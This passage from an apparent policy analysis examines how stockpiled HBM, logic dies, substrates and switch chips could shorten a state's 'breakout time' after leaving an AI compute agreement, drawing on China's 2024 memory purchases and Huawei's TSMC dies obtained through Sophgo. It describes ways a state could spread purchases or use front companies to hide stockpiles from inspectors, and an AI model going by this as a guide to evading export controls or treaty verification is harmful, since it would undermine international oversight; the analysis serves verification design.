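Stored memory saves time only if every other part of the package is ready too. Suppose the state has all its HBM but loses its foreign substrate suppliers on withdrawal, and domestic plants need six months to start delivering 25,000 substrates a month. Substrates then arrive on the same schedule that memory would have followed without a stockpile. The state still reaches its target in month 12, so its million stored HBM stacks save no time. Even a cheap part can cause this delay, since the formula does not include price.

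The parts must also be compatible. Huawei's 950DT can't use the company's older 16-gigabyte stacks, so *S* is zero for that accelerator no matter how many of those stacks are in the stockpile.

An inspector could therefore learn more from a complete set of parts than from a large store of one part. Half a million HBM stacks with no matching substrates may be a hedge against rising prices, but that explanation would be less convincing if the stockpile also included 60,000 matching substrates, the switch chips for a network and a die bank.

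Switches, transceivers and network cards don't appear in the formula because a plant can finish an accelerator without them, but they affect when a cluster can start working. At CloudMatrix's ratio, 100,000 accelerators would need about 117,000 switch chips. If these chips arrived in month 12, a state that had finished its accelerators in month 4 would have to wait eight months before it could train a model across them.

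### Packaging plants, buildings and power

A stockpile of parts, however large, does not increase the number of packages a plant can start each month. With full stores of dies and memory, cutting the plant's capacity from 40,000 packages a month to 20,000 would delay the finish from about month 4 to after month 7. Capping packaging capacity would therefore do the most to slow a state that held complete sets of parts.

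Packaging has recently been scarce even for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% as TSMC expanded, within a year, from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000. Epoch AI also found that the same four companies used more than 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM across 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. A withdrawing state would therefore probably find spare logic wafers before spare packaging lines. TSMC's expansion also suggests that a determined producer can add a lot of packaging capacity in a year, and a government could add it openly before withdrawal if it needed the capacity for permitted chips.

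The accelerators also need a data center, and even a fast data center project takes 4 to 12 months by Finke's figures. If a state began a 12-month project on the day it withdrew, storing HBM would save no time, because the data center wouldn't be ready until month 12. With a 4-month project, the data center would be finished before most of the accelerators, even if the state had stored all its memory.

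Stockpiling parts also doesn't reduce the power a cluster needs. By Patel and colleagues' rating of CloudMatrix, 100,000 of its accelerators are equivalent to about 78,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, so this cluster would need nearly 80 megawatts at the same efficiency, and more in practice because Huawei's hardware is less efficient. Installation adds further delay. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, clusters can take weeks or months to start working after the hardware is delivered.

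Breakout time is therefore the time until both the parts and the site are ready, plus installation time. A government could prepare the site before withdrawal by building a data center for permitted work. It could also replace older accelerators in an existing data center with the new ones. But a state with large data centers already has accelerators in them, and it might use those instead.

### Accelerators that are already installed

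If an agreement leaves existing accelerators in place, a withdrawing state could start training on them long before it finished any new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time could be too short if existing chips survive. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations in their draft. At the same efficiency, 11,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about a day.

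China has far more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the Chinese total at 1.12 million chips out of 20.2 million worldwide. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

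The Chinese count leaves out smuggled accelerators. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median brings China's total to about 1.8 million, excluding accelerators from 2026. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators that year. If these average about 0.6 H100-equivalents each, as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output implies, they would add about 1.2 million more.

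| Computing power | H100-equivalents | The 100,000 new accelerators as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 new accelerators in the example | 78,000 | 100% |
| Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 7% |
| The same with the median smuggling estimate | 1.8 million | 4% |
| The same with the 2026 shipment forecast | About 3 million | Under 3% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, end of 2025 | More than 14 million | Under 0.6% |

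The stored HBM contributes even less. In month 9 of the example, the state has 100,000 accelerators instead of 40,000. The extra 60,000 amount to about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the lowest estimate for China's installed total. They would hardly matter for the United States.

Much of the installed hardware may also be idle at any given moment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that only 10–30% of China's accelerators are operating at once, with a central estimate of 20%. If so, a government could take over many of them without shutting down many services. The assumption is contested, and changing it by one percentage point shifts the same analysis's estimated total by about 186,000 H100s.

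Where large installed fleets remain usable for training, a stockpile for one new cluster adds little to the danger. A stockpile would need far more memory to change that. A million new 910Cs would provide about 780,000 H100-equivalents, but they would need 10 million HBM stacks, and packaging the chips would take more than four years at the example's rate of 25,000 packages a month.

Stored networking equipment could matter much sooner than stored memory. China's accelerators are spread over many sites, and even Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. If an agreement relied on low-bandwidth connections to prevent training, stored switches and cables could remove that limit in the weeks or months it takes to install them. Making new accelerators would take longer, even with plenty of stored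 memory. Networking equipment would then rank ahead of HBM among the parts worth storing.

Getting the 100,000 accelerators in the example three months sooner would matter much more if a withdrawing state couldn't rely on its installed accelerators. Scher and colleagues propose gathering installed accelerators in declared facilities, partly so that other parties could disable them more easily if a state broke the agreement. Finke describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke doesn't assume that such keys will exist, but if they did, accelerators made after withdrawal that didn't need them might be the only ones the state could use. The same would be true if the parties had destroyed their existing accelerators but kept their fabs. In either case, the 100,000 new accelerators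 would be most or all of the state's usable computing power.

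## Trade and company reports on China's memory purchases before December 2024

Chinese technology companies bought foreign HBM through much of 2024, ahead of US export controls they expected. Reuters reported the purchases on August 6, in an article Dawn published as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). Its three unnamed sources said that Huawei, the internet company Baidu and several startups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early in the year. Tencent and some satellite manufacturers were buying too. One source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

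Most of the demand was for HBM2E, then two generations behind the newest memory. Huawei already used Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend accelerators. Samsung was also the only large maker with much to sell, because SK Hynix had sold out for 2024 and Micron had stopped selling HBM to China the year before. Samsung was struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements for newer HBM, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025). The buildup therefore depended heavily on Samsung, which had few better customers for its older memory.

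The buyers had plenty of warning. A week before its August report, Reuters wrote that the US planned to restrict HBM in a package of controls due that month. The package was delayed until December. By then, according to AI Frontiers, US officials had been signaling HBM controls for nine months.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on December 2, 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. It gave exporters until December 31 to comply with the HBM controls. Shipments already on their way on January 6 could arrive as late as February 3, nine weeks after the announcement. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis written that December by the research firm Rhodium Group, predicted a "furious rush" to buy before the deadline.

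### Which memory the rule covered

Accounts disagree about which generations of HBM the rule restricted. Patel and colleagues wrote that it applied to anything more advanced than HBM2E. Read literally, that would leave HBM2E free to export, and Huawei would have had no reason to hurry to buy it. Rhodium Group wrote that the rule covered HBM2E and above. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also concluded that the older HBM2 could still be exported to China, subject to checks on its use.

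The rule sets its limit by bandwidth density, the gigabytes a stack can transfer per second divided by its area in square millimeters. Any stack above 2 needs a license for export to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said that all HBM then in production exceeded that figure. The rule therefore covered HBM2E and any HBM2 still being made. Officials would normally refuse licenses for buyers headquartered in China.

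CSIS gave the threshold as 3.3, but in the rule that number is the upper limit for a license exception. Stacks below 3.3 can go to China without an individual license if a US or allied company sells them directly to the designer of the chip that will contain them and ships them straight to the packaging plant. If the plant's owner is neither American nor allied, the plant must return the finished packages, and the exporter must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent. A discrepancy of more than 1% blocks further shipments until the exporter resolves it. The exception does not cover memory for controlled AI chips, so it did not help Huawei. It is consistent with what US officials told CSIS, that they meant to allow HBM2 exports under strict conditions.

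The HBM controls also did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because other controls apply to the processor. South Korea's trade ministry said publicly that South Korean companies could limit their losses by switching to permitted forms of export, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Patel and colleagues report that intermediaries used the exemption for packaged memory to keep supplying China with Samsung HBM in early 2025. Because the revenues of the companies involved returned to normal, Patel and colleagues believe the trade stopped after they exposed it.

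### How many stacks China bought

Reuters's sources said in August 2024 that the size of the stockpile was hard to estimate. The most widely used figures came from SemiAnalysis in September 2025, when Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung had sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Including other suppliers and shipping routes, they put the total at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, or about 1.3 million if 80% of packages work.

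They attribute these numbers to company reports and their own analysis. Samsung reports revenue, not the number of HBM stacks it sells, so any such count depends on assumptions about prices and how much of Samsung's Chinese revenue came from HBM.

The details also changed between versions. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had stored 13 million stacks before any ban. The September total is for China as a whole and may include some memory that arrived after the deadline. The September article also places the 7 million stacks in the one-month gap, but then says Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter." AI Frontiers divides the total differently, with 6 million stacks from Samsung during the nine months of warnings and 7 million in the last month, which leaves nothing for other suppliers. Since 6 million is 13 million minus 7 million, this is probably the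 same estimate rather than independent support for it.

Samsung could not have made 7 million stacks in response to the announcement. HBM takes six months to produce, so anything Samsung shipped in December came from wafers started by about June. Seven million stacks was also a very large quantity for the industry at that time. World output in 2026 is roughly 90 million stacks, by the calculation given earlier, and Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand would double between 2024 and 2025. If output followed demand and did not fall in 2026, the world made at most 45 million stacks in 2024, or fewer than 4 million a month.

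Samsung would then have shipped almost two months of the world's output to one country in about four weeks. Even over the whole fourth quarter, 7 million stacks would be more than 60% of what all manufacturers made. Samsung could have supplied that many only from a large inventory of older memory, which it may have had, since it was losing Nvidia's business and could see the same warnings as its customers. But the 7 million figure is the least certain part of the estimate, and a rush lasting the whole quarter is more plausible than one confined to December.

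China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue provides another check. Wang put it at 20% for 2024, but he was writing in December, so his figure could hardly have included the last few weeks. At the end of January 2025, analysts cited by The Edge Malaysia still gave about 20%. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Samsung had sold China 4.4 million stacks before the announcement. If those made up 20% of its HBM revenue up to then, another 7 million at the same price would have raised China's share for the year to well over a third. The analysts may have been repeating an old number, but if not, the final rush was much smaller than 7 million stacks.

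The analysts' 20% figure for China may include revenue from memory that arrived inside Nvidia's products and that Huawei was not storing. The Asia Business Daily notes that Samsung also supplied memory for the H20, an accelerator Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

The lowest estimate measures use rather than purchases. Wang reported that Chinese-designed accelerators used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, which would be fewer than 450,000 stacks. That is too low if Patel and colleagues are right that Huawei alone shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, since each contains several stacks. But even at eight stacks each, those Ascends would have used only about 4 million stacks. If China bought 13 million, most were still in storage when the controls took effect.

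### Samsung's accounts and Korean trade figures

Samsung's statements are consistent with a late rush. Its HBM sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 were 1.9 times those of the third, according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Supply Enhanced HBM3E by Q1 End* (2025), though Samsung had expected more. Samsung (2025) reported that HBM sales fell the following quarter, partly because of export controls. According to Fidelity's *Samsung Q1 profit to drop 21% on weak AI chip sales*, Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, estimated that Chinese customers had moved purchases up to the fourth quarter to get ahead of new restrictions. His estimate is the clearest outside support for the timing, but he did not say how many stacks they bought.

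Samsung explained the same rise and fall differently. It told investors that it had expanded HBM3E sales to GPU makers and data centers in the fourth quarter, and that customers then held off buying while they waited for an improved version. Samsung (2025) partly credited HBM for its record fourth-quarter memory revenue and did not mention China.

Samsung's annual accounts show a much larger increase in China, but that figure covers all products. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reports that Samsung's sales there rose 53.8% in 2024 to 64.93 trillion won, making China its largest market. TrendForce's *Samsung & SK Hynix Post Strong 2024 Sales in China* (2025) attributes the growth to Chinese subsidies for replacing old consumer goods and to companies that stockpiled ordinary memory in case of tariffs.

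SK Hynix is a useful comparison because it sold most of its HBM to US customers. HBM made up more than 40% of its DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter, according to TechPowerUp. Yet sales at its main Chinese sales subsidiary, which handles DRAM and flash memory, rose 64.3% in 2024. A Korean memory maker could evidently grow that fast in China without selling much HBM there, so Samsung's growth is weak evidence of the stockpile's size.

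Korean trade data are even harder to connect to the rush to buy HBM. South Korea's chip exports to China were 22.5% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier and 31.8% lower in February. Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* (2025) links the decline to the HBM controls. But exports fell by about $3.5 billion over the two months, while HBM sales at their pace before the rush would have been worth less than $200 million.

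The table makes the same comparison for Samsung's accounts. It values each stack at $140 to $240, the two prices used earlier, and converts at about 1,450 won to the dollar. The Asia Business Daily reported the change in Samsung's memory sales.

| Published figure | Amount | HBM that SemiAnalysis's estimate implies | HBM as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in Samsung's sales in China, 2024 | 22.7 trillion won | 11.4 million stacks | 10–18% |
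| Samsung's memory sales, fourth quarter of 2024 | 23 trillion won | 7 million stacks | 6–11% |
| Fall in Samsung's memory sales, first quarter of 2025 | 3.9 trillion won | 7 million stacks | 36–62% |
| Fall in South Korea's chip exports to China, January and February 2025 | $3.5 billion | 0.8 million stacks, two months at the earlier pace | 3–6% |

Samsung's fourth-quarter revenue could include sales of 7 million stacks without looking unusual, and losing those sales could explain about half of the fall that followed. The accounts are therefore consistent with SemiAnalysis's figure, but they would also be consistent with half as many stacks. The Korean trade ministry said that Samsung's HBM exports to China were small relative to its sales, but that would be true even of 11.4 million stacks, which at these prices would be only 1–2% of Samsung's revenue for the year.

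Reporting from the time and Samsung's account of its later losses make it very likely that a large buildup took place. The figure of 13 million stacks depends on one firm's analysis and could be several million too high without contradicting these accounts.

### Earlier cut-offs

Chinese buyers had time to stockpile memory in 2024 because the US warned them for months and then delayed enforcement. AI Frontiers recommends giving as little notice as possible of future controls, but acknowledges that this leaves less time to consult allies, whose agreement the US wanted.

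Huawei had been through a similar cut-off in 2020, when the US stopped TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. CSIS explains that the US claimed authority over these chips because TSMC made them with American equipment. That rule also had a 120-day delay, until mid-September 2020, during which TSMC could deliver chips it had already begun making. Huawei used the period to stockpile chips. There are fewer public figures for what it received than for HBM, so the episode is better evidence that buyers stockpile during such delays than of how much they obtain. The 2020 delay covered only chips already in production, whereas in December 2024 Samsung could ship any HBM it had.

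Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking tools ahead of expected controls, over a longer period. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often match new US controls about six months late, or not at all. Chinese fabs use the gap to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected the US to put it on a trade blacklist, but the US never did. AI Frontiers cites an analysis suggesting that CXMT has enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

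Customs records provide better evidence about chipmaking tools than about memory. Rhodium Group found that the average price of China's imported lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024. Over the same period, the Dutch manufacturer ASML's average price for comparable machines rose only about 20% worldwide, so Chinese fabs must have been switching to much more advanced models. Import prices for restricted types of equipment peaked in the second half of 2023 and leveled off after the US, Dutch and Japanese controls were in place. Toolmakers attributed their record sales to China's investment in older kinds of chips, which did account for part of the increase.

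A stored stack of HBM can go into only one accelerator, but a stored tool raises a plant's monthly capacity for years. For a state whose HBM output is far below what its logic fabs could use, as China's was in 2026, storing tools may be worth more than a single large purchase of stacks.

### Comparison with leaving an agreement

A government planning to leave an AI agreement could buy parts much as the Chinese companies did in 2024. Those companies expected to lose access at a roughly predictable date, and their purchases were legal. They also had an ordinary business reason to buy, since they sold or used accelerators that needed the memory. Journalists knew about the buildup four months before the rule appeared, but two years later outsiders still can't say how many stacks the companies bought. An inspector with access to Samsung's delivery records would not have had to guess from its revenue.

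The buyers in these reports were companies, and the reports do not describe a government program. A state that wanted one large cluster would have to pool scattered stocks like these, either by arranging the purchases itself or by taking the parts when it withdrew from the agreement.

The parallel is weaker on timing, because a withdrawing government would choose its own date instead of hurrying to meet one set by the US. It could spread its purchases out. Buying thirteen million stacks over five years would mean 2.6 million a year, about 3% of the world's output in 2026, with no final rush for an analyst to notice. However, its oldest stacks would be five years old by the time it left, while Huawei could put its memory into products almost at once.

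China had also made no promise to limit its stocks, so its companies had little to hide from inspectors. Storing the same parts might violate an AI agreement, depending on its text. A party to such an agreement would have to conceal or justify its purchases, which would probably slow it down.

In December 2024, the month's delay before enforcement helped the buyers, whereas a treaty's notice period is meant to give the other parties time to respond. But if their companies keep selling HBM and switches during that period, the withdrawing state can buy whatever it still lacks. Under the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, if exporters took a month to stop selling, the state would have a quarter of the period to finish its stockpile.

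## Teardowns and enforcement records on dies bought through intermediaries

Huawei also needed logic dies to go with its stored memory. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying the company since September 2020, but Huawei obtained millions of TSMC-made dies, reportedly through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Unlike the HBM purchases, the die orders evaded a ban already in force, so they are closer to what a party would have to do to hide a die bank from treaty inspectors.

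### How the dies came to light

Until late 2024, press reports said that SMIC made the Ascend 910B. On October 9 of that year, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, reported finding a 910B on a Huawei card for training AI, according to Asia Times. TechInsights identified the logic die as TSMC's. Two days later, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for a customer had ended up with Huawei, a Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). TSMC stopped shipping to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. Taiwan's economics ministry called the customer "an old client" that had worked with TSMC since before the 2020 ban.

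Reuters then reported that Sophgo had ordered dies from TSMC that were identical to the one in the 910B. TrendForce noted that it was still unclear how the dies had reached Huawei. Sophgo, an affiliate of the cryptocurrency equipment maker Bitmain, denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and gave TSMC a report to support its denial. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since then.

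Huawei's and TSMC's statements could both be literally true if another company placed the orders. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with later accounts from Washington. In a 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and dated the orders to 2023 and 2024. No court has ruled on the matter.

### What a teardown can show

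In a teardown, analysts open the package, photograph the dies and examine the transistors and wiring under a microscope. Each fab's process leaves recognizable structures, so the analysts can usually tell which company made a die, regardless of the label, but not who ordered it.

*Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, a Tom's Hardware article written soon after the 910B finding, offered two innocent explanations for it. Huawei might have been selling old stock, since TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 before the ban, or the US government might have licensed new supplies. The article described old stock as an unlikely source for more than half a million processors in 2024 alone. The strongest evidence for diversion was the match with Sophgo's order, which Reuters learned of from its sources rather than from the chip.

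The date a fab made a die is harder to establish. Markings on the silicon usually identify the design and its version, while codes on the package show when a plant assembled the package. A die stored for a year before packaging can therefore look just like a new one.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its initial analyses of the 910C, and by October the press was reporting that the chip contained TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that this was the die TechInsights had analyzed a year earlier, not a more recent one, and that TSMC had stopped making and selling it. If so, Huawei was using stockpiled dies. But an outside laboratory can't check whether production stopped, because the proof is in TSMC's records. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues had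 reported a rumor that wafers were still reaching Huawei through another company, but said they could not verify it.

Teardowns are even weaker evidence of quantity. Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and found TSMC dies in every one. This suggests that TSMC made most of the dies then in use, but how strongly depends on how many chips they opened. If ten chips picked at random all contained TSMC dies, up to about a quarter of all Ascends could still contain dies from another fab, at the 95% confidence level. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of TSMC's share, but it would not show whether Huawei had 100,000 dies or 3 million.

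A laboratory also needs a product to take apart. TechInsights could find TSMC's dies because Huawei was putting them into accelerators and selling them. A state saving its dies for a breakout would not sell them, so teardowns would probably reveal the die bank only after the state had left the agreement and started using it.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

Patel and colleagues say their total of 2.9 million dies is enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, but that would be true only if every package worked.

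CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a lower figure from government officials, who said TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. CSIS calculated that these would make a million 910Cs, but its industry sources said only about 75% survived packaging. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, estimated about 3 million dies, according to 3DTested.

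Patel and colleagues say Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. Epoch AI and Moolenaar's letter give the same figure, but the letter cites Patel and colleagues, and Epoch AI may be repeating them too, so their agreement is little extra evidence for it.

The $500 million value is at least consistent with 2.9 million dies. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, it would buy 50,000 wafers, which could hold 4 million dies, and about 73% of those would have to work. CSIS reports that only about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to the same TSMC process in 2020. At that rate, Huawei would get about 1.7 million working dies. Huawei's rate was probably higher, because its die is smaller than Nvidia's and TSMC had four more years to improve the process.

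| Basis of the estimate | Logic dies | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs if 75% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million of wafers, with 41.5% of dies good | 1.7 million | 830,000 | 620,000 |
| Officials who spoke to CSIS | More than 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.1 million |
| Heim | About 3 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |

The officials' figure of "more than 2 million" is probably the safest minimum. TSMC has been giving the authorities information and documents since October 2024, so some officials may have seen delivery records, whereas Patel and colleagues rely on their own model of the industry. Their estimate of 2.9 million doesn't contradict the officials' figure, and a range of 2 to 3 million fits all the published counts.

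A store of that size was worth far more to Huawei than its price. CSIS's sources said SMIC was producing about 20,000 wafers a month on its comparable process, with about 16 fully working 910B dies on each. At that rate, SMIC would have needed nine months to make 2.9 million dies, even if it used the entire output for them and made no phone chips. By the same estimate, Huawei had enough dies for 28 clusters of a hundred CloudMatrix systems each, even if a quarter of the packages failed.

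The number of dies also roughly matched the amount of memory. Both the 910B and the 910C use four HBM stacks per die, so 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks, and Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million. The die and memory figures come from the same firm, and Huawei was also getting dies from SMIC, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, someone who knew only about the memory could have asked which fab would make the dies for it.

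### The US investigation

By October 18, 2024, the press was reporting that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had supplied Huawei. In April 2025, two people familiar with the case told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. Claims Journal carried the story as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), which notes that penalties of that size are rare.

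Some later accounts treated the penalty as a fact. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined," and Notebookcheck wrote in October that it had been. That appears to be wrong. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) described the chip-equipment maker's penalty as the bureau's second-highest ever. The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023, so a billion-dollar penalty on TSMC would have made Applied Materials' the third-highest. Moolenaar still called the TSMC penalty "potential" in August 2026, and there has been no sign of a settlement since.

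The reported penalty gives a rough indication of how much Sophgo bought. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, according to TechSpot, so a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million. This figure does not independently confirm the estimate by Patel and colleagues, who published eight days after the Reuters story and may have worked backward from the fine. The final penalty might also be a poor guide to sales, since Seagate's was only about 27% of the $1.1 billion in drives it had shipped to Huawei. The same proportion of $500 million would be about $136 million.

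A finished enforcement file could settle most of these questions, since investigators can demand orders, invoices and delivery records. But almost two years after TSMC reported the diversion, the public still had only anonymous accounts and estimates. In a similarly slow case, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024 and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said the criminal investigation was still under way.

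Parties to an AI agreement could not wait that long. Under a four-month notice period like the one Finke recommends, a state could leave, package its dies and start training well before such a case ended. TSMC responded much faster, stopping deliveries as soon as it knew where the dies had gone. That kept Huawei from getting more of them but did not recover the ones it already had. An agreement would therefore need a way to freeze suspicious stocks during an investigation.

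### The reported store of switch chips

Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies also ordered the TSMC-made switch chips that Huawei is reportedly storing. They think Huawei obtained its data-center processor the same way, and that TSMC made it on a more advanced process than the one used for the Ascend dies.

This is one firm's inference. Patel and colleagues gave no number of stored switches, and no official or teardown laboratory appears to have confirmed the claim. Huawei had a motive, because the orders would free capacity at SMIC, but a motive and a similar earlier case do not prove the claim.

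A teardown of a switch chip from a CloudMatrix system could test part of the claim by showing who made the chip, but it would not show how many are stockpiled. Huawei would need about 1.2 million switch chips to network 1.05 million 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems, so a stockpile of a few thousand would affect breakout time very differently from one large enough to match the die bank.

Checks that cover only AI processors would also miss switch chips. If a fab asked whether such a chip was an AI accelerator, the buyer could truthfully say no. To catch the diversion, the fab would have to find out who was going to use the chip.

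### What TSMC's customer checks missed

TSMC made all the diverted dies and would have known their size, their layout and how many wafers it had shipped, but it did not know who the end user was. In its annual report for 2024, it told investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into how customers use its chips, and that it can't fully prevent diversion.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that Sophgo's design should have raised alarms at TSMC, because it had tens of billions of transistors and must have been expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known firm with links to cryptocurrency mining. TSMC had also made an earlier Ascend die directly for Huawei, so it might have noticed similarities if it had compared the two. TSMC became more careful after the Sophgo case, and in 2025 it dropped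 PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, following an internal investigation.

The US government responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, which requires fabs to treat any chip made on a process of 16 nanometers or below as a restricted AI chip unless an exception applies. The rule also covers packaging companies. Moolenaar explained that customers could previously lie about a chip's specifications and its end user. CSIS expected the rule's list of approved designers to shut out shell companies, but warned that a designer on the list might be tempted to pass chips on to Huawei.

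By 2026 it was unclear how far the rule still applied. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the rule depended on a worldwide license requirement in another regulation, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025. Moolenaar, a Republican, asked for clarification on the same point, though he understood that TSMC and other fabs were still following the rule. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says that in November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule under which fabs can no longer rely on customers' specifications. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, which threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

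Inspectors under an AI agreement would have an advantage over TSMC if they could follow dies after they left the fab. They could compare the number of dies a customer received with the number of accelerators its packaging plant produced, and ask to see any dies that were missing. A shortfall of 2 million dies would still need explaining if the customer had a good reputation or a long history with the fab.

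They could also avoid delaying ordinary chips by focusing on large dies. The 910B's die is about 665 square millimeters, roughly six times the area of a Huawei phone processor from 2023. But the size limit would have to fall over time, because Huawei has already reduced the dies in its Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimeters each, and a designer can split the same computing power among even smaller ones.

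## Production data on what the stockpiles bought Huawei in 2025 and 2026

By early February 2025, Huawei had large stores of TSMC dies and Samsung memory and no legal way to add to them. Its output since then is the closest thing to a test of what a company can produce from stored parts. Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so the test relies on outside estimates.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, including 653,000 of the more powerful 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expected to ship 1.5 million in 2026.

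The 2024 figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made only 200,000 910Bs that year. If those reports are right, output roughly quadrupled in 2025 instead of growing by about 60%. Epoch AI takes other inputs from SemiAnalysis, so their 2025 estimates may not be independent, and the agreement between them may mean little.

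Unit counts overstate the growth in 2026, because many of the new accelerators are weaker than the 910C. By Epoch AI's measure, a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, and an Ascend 950 has about 0.5 times. If a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C, Huawei's output rose from about 560,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026, an increase of nearly 60%, while the number of accelerators grew by almost 90%.

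### How much memory was left

Epoch AI calculated how many of the stored HBM stacks remained at the end of 2025. It started from 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks and assumed that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei used this memory in roughly 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. The finished accelerators contain about 6.1 million stacks, and making them would have used 7.6 million at a packaging yield of 80%.

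That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 by assuming that Huawei also obtained some foreign memory in 2025, after the controls took effect. To estimate how much, it treated two distributors' published monthly revenue above their normal level as HBM sales, converted that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and again assumed that Huawei received 80%. If Huawei put this memory into its 2025 accelerators, it would have kept enough of the older stock for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

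Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, and its assumed price is a weakness. Chinese chipmakers typically pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, according to people quoted in Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to enough memory for only 50,000 accelerators. Epoch AI also assumes this memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, and it is unclear whether Huawei could have used it in 910Cs designed around HBM2E.

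The remaining stock is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so modest changes to the inputs alter it greatly.

| Assumptions | Stacks Huawei received | Stored stacks used by end of 2025 | Stacks left | 910Cs they support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
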